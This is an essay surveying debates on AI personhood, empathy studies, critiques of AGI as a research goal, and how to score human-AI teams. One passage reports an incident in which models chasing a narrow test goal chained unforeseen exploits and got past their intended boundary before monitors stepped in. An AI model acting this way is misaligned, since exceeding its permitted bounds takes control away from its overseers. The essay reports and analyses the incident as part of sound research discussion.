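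Ubuntu does not necessarily exclude machines from personhood. Wareham (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence and African conceptions of personhood* that an African account of personhood that seems to exclude AI could admit AI as persons. Wright similarly takes Mhlambi's account to mean that a machine's claim to personhood would depend on how it served its community, rather than on how well it reasons by itself.

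A more serious difficulty is that basing human rights on personhood is risky if people can lose their personhood. Someone who has done great harm, or is too ill to do anything for others, still needs protection. Distinguishing biological humanity from full personhood helps only if basic rights belong to everyone who is biologically human.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a large model is more like writing, print or a market than a new mind, because it lets people use what many others have already worked out. A market price combines the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, but people don't usually ask whether the market is smarter than a shopkeeper. On this view, a contest between a person and a language model would be between one person and the recorded work of millions.

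In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton makes a similar point about comforting messages. At a livestock fair in 1906, hundreds of people guessed the weight of a cow, and the average was closer to the true weight than most individual guesses. Thornton thinks a model trained on many human attempts to console people smooths out individual mistakes in the same way.

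This explains polished averages of human work better than discoveries. Averaging everything mathematicians had written about the Riemann hypothesis would not have produced a proof, because none of them had one. A technology can learn everything from people and still do something that none of them could do.

### Is replacement a category error?

Fenoglio (2026) makes the boldest version of the critique in *Asymmetric Communication*, calling the idea that machines could replace human intelligence a category error, a confusion of two different kinds of thing. Fenoglio relies partly on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment, so other people can ask for your reasons and hold you responsible if you are wrong.

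Suppose the law firm's software drafts a faulty clause. People decide that the clause is faulty, and the lawyers answer to the client for it. The clause also had no standing until someone accepted it. Fenoglio argues that this would be true however good the software became, because greater ability would not give it a place among people who hold one another to account.

Fenoglio acknowledges that no performance by a machine could refute this claim. The claim therefore gives no basis for predicting what machines will be unable to do. Fenoglio points out that cars took over many of the horse's functions without reproducing its physiology. But cars still put most working horses out of work, and software that has never made a commitment to anyone can take a translator's job.

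A machine can also be dangerous without being an agent in Fenoglio's sense. The paper discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July 2026. Models pursuing a narrow goal in a test combined several unforeseen exploits and got past their intended boundary. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy" and holds the people who set the goal and the permissions responsible. That seems right about responsibility, but human monitors intervened only after the models had passed the boundary.

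The argument is most useful on accountability. A client who loses money through a bad contract needs someone to sue, and cannot recover the money from a program. This could change, since the law already lets companies, which have no minds of their own, sign contracts and be sued. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a similar legal status, and denies only that a machine could gain it just by becoming more capable.

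### The same reply under two labels

Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited by the Association for Psychological Science. If the value of sympathy depends partly on who offers it, people should respond differently to the same kind of message when they believe a person wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, through nine studies with 6,282 participants.

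In one of the studies, participants described a recent emotional experience. The researchers told some that an AI would reply and others that another participant would. Everyone waited 60 seconds and then read a reply from GPT-4. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study as a class project with a different model.

| | Rubin and colleagues | Zhao |
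|---|---|---|
| Participants | 725 | 272 |
| Model that wrote the replies | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Effect of the human label on perceived empathy | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Effect on shared warmth, energy and trust | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Each effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.34 would mean that a random person shown the human label gave a higher rating than a random person shown the AI label about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. In Zhao's study, the average rating for shared warmth, energy and trust was 78 out of 100 with the human label and 70 with the AI label, so people who thought they were hearing from a machine still responded quite warmly.

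The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that labeling a reply as human or AI hardly affected participants' ratings when the reply mainly showed understanding, but mattered more when it expressed shared feeling or care. Participants also rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected that AI had helped with it, although Zhao found no clear effect of this kind in a smaller sample.

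Rubin and colleagues also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and waiting for a human one, and many waited. Some chose to wait just so that a person would read about their experience, even though that person would not reply. Scoring only the replies would miss what these participants evidently valued, because there was no reply to score.

Machines often do better when their words also differ from people's. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a study in which participants judged answers from doctors and a chatbot, and were sometimes told the wrong source. They found the chatbot's answers more empathic regardless of who they were told had written them, and found any answer more empathic when they believed it came from a doctor. They gave the highest ratings to chatbot answers attributed to a doctor. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*,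 Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues suggest that models have learned a formula people like, which includes validating feelings and paraphrasing what the person said.

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a machine. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, therefore labelled every reply honestly. Participants imagined situations such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, then chose a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In three studies they chose the human deck 57, 58 and 62 per cent of the time, but gave the AI replies higher ratings.

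Ratings differed by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the two studies where undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. The difference fell to about 0.2 in the study that used carefully selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders. The quality of the human baseline therefore matters as much when comparing sympathy as when comparing work on contracts. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes another experiment, in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the replies were labeled accurately.

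Wenger and colleagues found that participants chose humans more often even though they thought more effort had gone into the AI replies. That counts against the idea that people choose the replies they rate lower because human sympathy takes time and attention and a chatbot's doesn't. The psychologist Desmond Ong offers a different reason in the Association for Psychological Science's article. He argues that empathy builds a relationship, so that in future "if I need help, I can turn to you". No such relationship could develop in these experiments, where the other person was a stranger, but participants may have been following a habit that makes more sense among friends.

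The study by Rubin and colleagues is good evidence that people do not value a reply only for its words, because AI wrote the replies for both groups. It does not show that people are right to care who wrote a reply. If they rated a letter lower because a woman had signed it, the obvious explanation would be prejudice. Caring about the author is more legitimate when the author's identity carries information. You can infer from a friend's sympathetic message that the friend thought about you, but not if you learn that a chatbot wrote it, even though the words are the same.

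These experiments also provide little evidence about how people develop. Ong worries that people who take every problem to an agreeable machine may not learn to cope by themselves or to deal with friends who disagree with them. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks what happens to relational personhood when machines that only simulate social life mediate many everyday interactions. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years rather than study a single exchange of messages.

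### What matters and what machines can do

Critics of the comparison often mix claims about what matters with claims about what machines cannot do, and the second kind can go out of date. In 2024 Vallor called systems such as ChatGPT "mindless mechanical remixers and regurgitators of culture". They may still be mindless, but "regurgitators" now looks wrong because, for example, the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduced a completely new construction.

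Vallor also describes AI as only calculating paths through a mathematical space and returning symbols. This describes how AI works but places no obvious limit on what it can do. The same is true of describing a brain as cells passing chemicals to one another.

The same distinction applies to empathy. The experiments show that machines can write words that comfort people, but no rating of those words can show whether the machine cares about the person it is comforting. Research on whether models can monitor themselves can't show this either. Fenoglio describes experiments from 2025 in which the researcher Jack Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. They sometimes did, but unreliably, and a machine could pass such a test perfectly without feeling anything.

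Vallor's case about value would hold even if a future machine were conscious, kind and better than everyone at every task. It would still be wrong to judge people's worth by the work they finished that day, just as it is wrong now, when nearly everyone could find somebody more productive. Her case therefore has the least need of her claim that AI is "dark inside", which is also the part of the essay that future evidence is most likely to challenge.

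But people can lose work to machines even when others value human help more. In the experiments by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose the AI about four times in ten, although the human replies were free and arrived just as quickly. In a health service, by contrast, staff have to be paid and patients have to wait for them. The manager who decides whether to buy a chatbot is also rarely the person who needs comforting. A chatbot could therefore answer most messages even if most patients would rather hear from a nurse.

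## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

Vallor objects that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter leaves out much of what people value. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, argues more broadly that every definition of AGI implies a judgment about what is valuable, even if it looks purely technical. If so, researchers who adopt AGI as their goal also adopt somebody's values, often without knowing whose they are.

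### Intelligence as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. "Generous" is thick, because calling a woman generous describes what she does with her money and praises her for it, while "tall" only describes. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that intelligence is thick too, like health and well-being. Anyone who designs a test of intelligence therefore has to decide which behaviour is worth rewarding, and data about behaviour can't settle that question.

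Aguilera Briones similarly compares intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which rival groups keep disputing even when they agree on the facts. In 2023, for instance, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, so more tests of the same kind would not have settled the dispute.

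Measurements can be useful even when the definition behind them includes a value judgement. Doctors define high blood pressure partly by how much risk of illness they consider acceptable, and a reading is informative because nearly everyone wants to avoid a stroke. People agree much less about how much closing a sale should count, compared with calming a frightened child, when judging whether machines have surpassed humans.

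*Unsocial Intelligence* draws on a long dispute about human intelligence tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *g*. Critics object that the tests are unfair to some groups. Teachers' expectations can affect scores, as can a test-taker's anxiety about confirming a stereotype, and standard test conditions may hide what disabled people can do in ordinary life.

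Critics also doubt that factor analysis, the statistical method behind *g*, can show why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Suppose pupils with large vocabularies also tend to be good at number puzzles. A general mental ability could explain this, but so could schools that teach both well, or reading skill that helps pupils understand the puzzles. Factor analysis cannot rule out these alternatives. AI models' scores on different tests also rise and fall together. A general ability may explain this, or developers who spend more on training may improve many separate abilities at once.

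The tests may be circular as well. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He worried that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by intelligence in favour of the part they could measure.

These objections are stronger against the idea that *g* is a real thing inside the head than against mental testing as a whole. Hendrycks and colleagues base their ten domains on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Sarma and colleagues call the most empirically validated model of human cognition. But even a perfect account of human abilities would not show that a machine should have the same ones.

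### The values inside the definitions

OpenAI's charter explicitly puts economic value first. So does the "Modern Turing Test" that Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed with Michael Bhaskar. To pass, a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. The test measures only profit, so a machine could pass by selling something addictive, and unpaid work such as looking after elderly people would not count.

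*Unsocial Intelligence* argues that leaving out physical tasks is also a value judgement, because it ranks mental work above physical work and influences what companies build. The Google DeepMind levels exclude physical tasks without explanation, although such tasks seem no harder to define. The reason may be that testing robots is slow and expensive, but that isn't evidence that physical work matters less than mental work.

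Some definitions of AGI require a machine to think as people do, or even to be conscious, while others consider only results. Google DeepMind's team preferred to define AGI by results because they are easier to test. A definition based on results suits an employer, but it also affects which research gets funded. One researcher who studies consciousness in AI knew of no grants for the subject in 2023.

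Definitions also differ on whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, a system is more intelligent the better it achieves its goals, whatever they are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's famous example is a machine that uses all its intelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart suggest that an intelligent machine might instead be able to question its orders. This would be welcome if the orders were foolish, but the machine could also refuse good orders, so the choice of definition is partly about safety.

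Google DeepMind's team presented its levels in neutral-sounding terms, as a common language for comparing systems. But it also made two decisions that depend on views about what matters, though both seem sensible. It rejected definitions based on economic value alone, and it rejected Suleyman's test partly because the test might encourage machines to pursue aims their makers never intended.

### Six traps

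Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI should not guide the whole field, because talk of AGI worsens six "traps", or obstacles to choosing goals well.

They call the first the Illusion of Consensus, a false impression of agreement that comes from using the same word. In January 2025, at the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project, Masayoshi Son of the investment company SoftBank told President Trump to expect AGI within his term. In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) asked three of the paper's authors about this promise. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier), wondered what people thought Son was talking about. An investor, a general and a biologist could all have welcomed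 the news while imagining different machines.

Supercharging Bad Science means that vague concepts and careless experiments in pursuit of AGI make existing weaknesses in AI research worse. For example, one team cited a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without showing that it resembled what people mean by the word. Researchers also confuse exploring with testing a prediction. If someone tries twenty useless changes to a model and accepts any result that had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one change will seem to work. It would be misleading to present that change as the one the experiment was designed to test. When the prediction is only that a method brings AGI closer, almost any improvement can seem to confirm it.

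Researchers fall into the trap of Presuming Value-Neutrality when they treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. One of the paper's examples is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, whose formula gives simple environments the most weight. That weighting is a choice about what matters, even though the formula looks purely mathematical.

In a Goal Lottery, a goal succeeds because of luck or incentives rather than merit. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades while the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, an older approach. Neural networks returned in the 2010s partly because suitable chips had become widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see a similar problem when researchers pursue top benchmark scores for money and reputation, and when OpenAI defines AGI by economic value.

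Generality Debt takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers usually test a product under its normal operating conditions, which a system meant to act in any environment doesn't have. Margaret Mitchell told Hendrix that developers do the same thing with training data. They combine newspapers, social media posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, then call the result "general" without working out what the system has learned.

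Normalized Exclusion is the habit of leaving communities and other disciplines out of decisions about AI. Image-recognition software mistook Black people for gorillas in 2015, and according to the paper, the problem persisted more than eight years later. Eryk Salvaggio, a co-author, told Hendrix that exclusion can sustain itself because people who doubt AGI are less likely to join the field, and the people who do join decide whose work to reward.

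### Specific goals, several goals and more people

The paper's first recommendation is to set highly specific goals. Margaret Mitchell would ask policymakers what a technology should be useful for and what its makers must do to demonstrate that usefulness. A clinic could check, for example, whether software had helped it diagnose tuberculosis sooner. Being specific makes it easier to see whether a goal is worthwhile, but a specific goal may still not be worth pursuing. Benchmark scores are very specific goals, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count the pursuit of them as a trap.

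They also recommend pursuing several goals by different methods and spreading computing power more evenly among them. Margaret Mitchell, who used to work on technology to assist people, told Hendrix that such work gets sidelined when everyone pursues AGI. Following the recommendation would also have protected neural network research during the decades when it was unpopular and nobody could be sure which approach would succeed.

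Finally, the critics want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, workers who label training data, and others whom AI affects. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debate an issue, rather than a referendum on every technical question. It argues that publishing the reasons for a decision isn't enough. Governments review summaries of the international reports on climate change, but 89 per cent of those reviews came from developed countries, and most people know too little about carbon accounting to challenge the figures. However, companies can ignore what the public decides. If an assembly decided that AI should help with elderly care, nothing would oblige a laboratory to build the system.

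### Whose goal is it?

Most researchers may not share the goal of AGI, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want them to give up. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Respondents could choose more than one research goal, and only 16.2 per cent chose creating intelligent technology, compared with 72.5 per cent for adding to scientific knowledge and 58.1 per cent for creating useful technology. The question did not mention AGI, and most respondents were academics. Højer and colleagues think even 16.2 per cent may be too high, because the survey probably attracted people with a particular interest in intelligence.

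In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to pursuing AGI directly, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Many AGI researchers would say they are doing both, so the figures overstate opposition to AGI.

The goal of building AGI has a large influence on investment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, which was partly meant to pay for building AGI, and a later investment that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. A paper addressed to researchers can have only a limited effect, because they can stop using AGI to justify their experiments, but a few companies and their investors control most of the spending.

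### The case for a shared goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply to people who think AGI is a good goal that only needs a better definition. They accept that Google DeepMind's levels of AGI deal with some of the traps, for instance by making disagreements about goals and risks explicit. They also accept that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the rest.

They still reject AGI partly because a single unifying goal conflicts with their own recommendations for specific and varied goals. This will persuade only readers who already accept those recommendations. A better argument is that the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage exaggeration however carefully researchers define them. Margaret Mitchell predicted in March 2025 that organisations would announce AGI because so much money had gone into it. Huang and Brockman made their announcements within eighteen months, though that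 doesn't prove money was the reason.

The best independent defence of AGI as a goal starts with its value for coordinating research. People who work on vision, language and planning can easily lose touch, and a common aim gives them a reason to combine their work. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for groups of specialised systems instead of one enormous model, but still considers AGI a useful reference point for how much those systems should be able to do together.

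An ambitious goal can also attract talented people. Legg suggested the term AGI when the idea was unfashionable, and later co-founded a laboratory that pursued it. But nobody knows how many of the people who joined him would otherwise have worked in other areas, such as medical AI, or what they would have achieved there.

The success of general methods is the most persuasive part of this defence. Nilsson argued in 2005 for systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power tend to be much more effective than building human ways of thinking into a machine. *Unsocial Intelligence* replies that "effective" depends on the purpose, and that studying human thinking might still produce more useful systems. That is true, but the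 results since then favour Sutton. Claude, which found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, is a general-purpose model, so it can sometimes be useful to postpone deciding what a system is for.

Sutton's argument supports general methods more than AGI. Training neural networks is a general method, and researchers have used it to build both ChatGPT and AlphaFold, which does one narrow job. Even the success of general-purpose models is a reason to build broadly capable systems, but not to aim at outperforming people at most paid work.

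### Which traps belong to AGI?

Most of the six traps would exist without AGI. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that this was true of every problem in the paper's section on bad science. Researchers ran careless experiments and chased benchmark scores long before AGI became popular, and image-recognition software was failing Black users while it was still a narrow tool. The paper claims only that AGI makes such problems worse, and supports this with plausible examples. It doesn't compare AGI research with similar research that has another goal, so it can't show how much worse AGI makes them.

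Generality Debt is the trap most closely tied to AGI, because generality is part of the goal. Presuming Value-Neutrality is also a particular risk with AGI, since "general intelligence" sounds like something a scientist could discover without deciding what is good. With a goal such as curing malaria, the values are easier to see, and researchers can tell when they have reached it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer the field to have many goals, but if it wants only one, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". The table below shows whether that goal avoids the traps they identify.

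| Trap | Does "benefiting human beings" avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | No. Nearly everyone can agree to it without agreeing on who should benefit, or how |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Only if researchers first define the benefit they will measure |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Mostly. "Benefit" is openly a value judgement |
| Goal Lottery | No. Companies can choose the benefits that pay best |
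| Generality Debt | No. It can postpone the same decisions about what a system is for |
| Normalized Exclusion | Only if the people affected help to decide what counts as a benefit |

In its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) notes that philosophers dispute the meaning of "beneficial". Software that drafts contracts might lower clients' bills and leave trainee lawyers without work, and the proposed goal does not settle whether that would be a benefit overall. The goal would also require little change from companies that already promise to help everyone. OpenAI, for example, could adopt it without changing any of its plans.

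Blili-Hamelin and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that democratic procedures could settle disputes about who should benefit. But then the procedures, rather than the proposed goal, would settle those disputes, and they could be applied just as well to AGI. The proposed goal does have one clear advantage over AGI. Researchers can use established methods to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients, customers or students, while they still disagree about how to recognise AGI.

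## Can AI be judged by what people achieve with it?

Several researchers want to evaluate AI by giving it to people and seeing what they can do with it, which is a simple way to find out whether it benefits them. For example, they would score a lawyer working with a drafting system instead of scoring the system against the lawyer. Licklider and Engelbart wanted to judge computers in a similar way in the 1960s.

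### Scoring the team

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) describe the usual practice as the Replacement Paradigm, in which researchers consider a problem solved once the best system beats a human baseline by itself. They argue that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that test whether AI beats humans steer developers towards machines that replace people. They would rather measure how much more a person or a group can achieve with an AI than without one.

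They also think solo tests don't measure abilities a good partner needs. A drafting system that asks whether the buyer has already paid a deposit could save a lawyer an hour of corrections, but it would get no credit for the question on a benchmark that supplies every fact and requires a finished contract. Most benchmarks also give no credit for admitting uncertainty, adjusting to what the user already knows, or helping the user learn.

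Kulveit and colleagues would measure the quality and speed of the work, the effects on the person, and how smoothly person and machine cooperate. The effects on the person include what they learn, how much mental effort they need, and whether they accept the system's advice when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. These measures can conflict. A system might improve a firm's contracts but leave its lawyers feeling like clerks, so a single score for the team would depend on how much weight it gave to the lawyers' experience.

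Solo tests would remain useful for quick screening. Developers could then try designs on simulated users and reserve tests with real people for systems close to release. Kulveit and colleagues point out that safety researchers already evaluate human-AI teams when they test whether a model helps someone design a biological weapon.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, make a similar proposal, which follows from Brynjolfsson's earlier warning about the Turing Trap. They call their tests "centaur evaluations", after the half-human creature that gave human-computer chess teams their nickname. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains that the designer of such a test has to specify who takes part, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It summarises a model's performance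 as

Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the amount of text or computing the model may use, and L is the minutes of human time. Y is the person's solo score when K is zero and the AI's solo score when L is zero.

Suppose a drafting system working alone produces 85 acceptable contracts out of 100. If a lawyer spends ten minutes on each contract, that rises to 91, and if the lawyer spends an hour, it rises to 93. The first ten minutes add an average of 0.6 points per minute and the next fifty add only 0.04, so the firm can see roughly where more checking stops being worthwhile. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show this. The lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

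Some evidence suggests that the AI that performs a task best is not always the best assistant. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had AI models either do seven work tasks themselves or write guidance for a weaker model that did them. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the one that gave the best guidance. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the models. But the guidance went to another AI, and a panel of AI judges compared the results, so people might respond to the guidance differently.

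### Gain and synergy

Two quantities are easy to confuse when evaluating a team:

Augmentation gain = team's score − human's score alone

Synergy = team's score − the better of the human's and the AI's scores alone

If a lawyer gets 70 per cent of contracts right, an AI gets 85 per cent and the two together get 82 per cent, the augmentation gain is 12 points and the synergy is minus 3. The pair does better than the lawyer alone but worse than the AI alone. This could happen if, out of 100 contracts, the lawyer corrected three of the AI's fifteen failures and introduced errors into six that the AI had got right.

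The right measure depends on whether the AI could do the work alone. If the law requires a lawyer to approve every contract, the firm needs to know the gain. If the firm can send out the AI's drafts unchecked, it also needs to know the synergy, and in this example involving the lawyer would make the results worse.

Neither quantity is a good target for developers by itself. If a lawyer approved everything a perfect AI produced, the gain would be 30 points, although the lawyer contributed nothing. A company trying to maximise the gain could therefore build the machine that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Synergy can be higher when the AI is weaker. If the AI alone got 60 per cent and the team got 78, the synergy would be 8 points, but clients would receive worse contracts than in the original example. A useful evaluation has to report all three scores, for the lawyer alone, the AI alone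 and the team.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

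How well a team performed depended largely on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, teams on average beat both partners, with a synergy of 0.46. When the AI was better, teams on average did worse than the AI alone, with a synergy of −0.54. In one set of experiments, the same kind of participants used the same interface for different tasks. The team did better than either partner at identifying birds, where people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

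Most of these systems were much weaker than current models. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, and the average synergy on those tasks was −0.27. On open-ended tasks, such as writing or making images, it was 0.19, but with only 34 results, this was not clearly different from zero. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as people in an office would. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI could not attempt alone, which may be where a team is most useful.

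A study of doctors found a larger loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors who used GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors gained very little from using a model that performed much better than they did.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people, who each answered three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine with an AI, on mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. People averaged 55.5 per cent alone. GPT-4o scored 71 per cent alone, and a small Llama model scored 39 per cent. Working with an AI raised people's scores by an estimated 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama.

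Riedl and Weidmann call these improvements synergy, but they are augmentation gains as defined above, because they compare the team only with the person working alone. For Llama the two measures are the same, since people outperformed the model. For GPT-4o, adding the 24-point gain to the human average gives a team score of about 80 per cent, which is a synergy of roughly 8 or 9 points over the model alone. The two models were 32 points apart by themselves but only about six points apart when paired with a person, which supports the case for testing teams directly.

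People also did better with AI on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying answers. The benefit may have come from conversation. Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older set of experiments in which people received one-way advice from an AI, and found that these people did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

Studies with newer models have found less synergy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 people on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI alone got 68.9 per cent right. A system that chose between the AI's answer and the human majority's, according to how confident each was, got 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a system that always chose correctly could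 have improved on the AI's score by at most 8.9 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The AI scored 37.7 per cent, a difference of less than one question on a test of 122. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but did not clearly improve on those it got wrong.

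*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in tasks that resemble supervising AI. People and models made different mistakes, so combining the two could have helped a lot. But people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people without it.

| Experiment | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
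| Fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Doctors with GPT-4, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |
| Multiple choice with GPT-4o, from Riedl and Weidmann | 55.5% | 71% | About 80% | +24 | About +8 |
| Multiple choice with Llama, from Riedl and Weidmann | 55.5% | 39% | About 72% | +16 | +16 |
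| Questions where the AI was unsure, from Xu and colleagues | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% | +9.9 | +0.6 |

All six gains are positive, so they are weak evidence that a person is still needed. The synergies vary far more, and the doctors' result shows how much a team can lose when people don't know when to defer.

### What happens when the AI is much better?

As AI improves, the people checking its answers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers they could wrongly change. Suppose a person who would answer 70 per cent of questions correctly without help corrects 30 per cent of an AI's errors, but also wrongly changes 4 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows what happens if those two rates stay the same while the AI gets better.

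| AI alone | Points added by corrections | Points lost by wrong changes | Team | Gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9.0 | 2.8 | 76.2% | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| 85% | 4.5 | 3.4 | 86.1% | +16.1 | +1.1 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 92.7% | +22.7 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 4.0 | 95.3% | +25.3 | −3.7 |

Once the AI is right about 88 per cent of the time, the person no longer improves on its results, even though the augmentation gain keeps rising. People might learn to interfere less with the AI's answers, but someone who never interfered would add nothing to its results and so would have a synergy of zero.

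*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model. A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. Past the second point, people's mistakes in using the AI do more harm than their knowledge does good. The range between the two points gets narrower as the person and the AI rely on more of the same information. For example, it would be narrow for a lawyer who knows only what is in the firm's files, if the AI can read them too.

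After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and he played the first such match in 1998, in Spain. Online tournaments later allowed teams to use any people and programs they liked. In 2005, two amateurs skilled with chess software won the first tournament in a major series, in a field that included grandmasters.

According to *Modeling the Centaur*, human-computer teams in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 outperformed the best people and the best machines. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* found a less clear advantage after comparing 850 team performances with 849 by computers from the same years. It used a stronger, later program to evaluate the moves. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often their moves matched that program's top choice, but slightly fewer than half in a ranking by how serious their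 errors were.

In human-computer chess teams, the human's main job was often to decide which program to trust when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Eventually the programs became so strong that the human's choices no longer helped. In a 2017 tournament open to both programs and teams, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. Choosing between programs was still useful, but people were no longer the best at it. Researchers later combined up to ten chess systems, with a program choosing between them, and got better play than from DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

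The same may happen in other work. Coey (2026) argues that automating one part of a job makes it more profitable for companies to automate the tasks still left to people. If someone spends half their time programming and half coordinating with colleagues, halving the coordination time raises output by a third. If AI has already cut the programming time to zero, halving the coordination time doubles output.

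### What people might still add

People can add unusually little when they work with an AI at chess, because the rules fix the aim, both partners can see the whole board, and nobody is held liable for a lost game. In most work, people choose the aims, know things that the AI does not, and take responsibility for the result. A test would measure only some of these contributions.

A test can measure the value of human knowledge fairly directly. A lawyer working with an AI may remember that a client nearly went bankrupt over a late payment, and insist on a clause that the AI would have left out. The team would then do better than the AI alone. Testers could run the AI again with the lawyer's notes. If it did as well as the team, the lawyer had contributed information, which the firm could replace by keeping better records. If the team still did better, the lawyer had probably contributed judgement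 too. A test like GDPval, which supplies everything at the start, would measure neither contribution.

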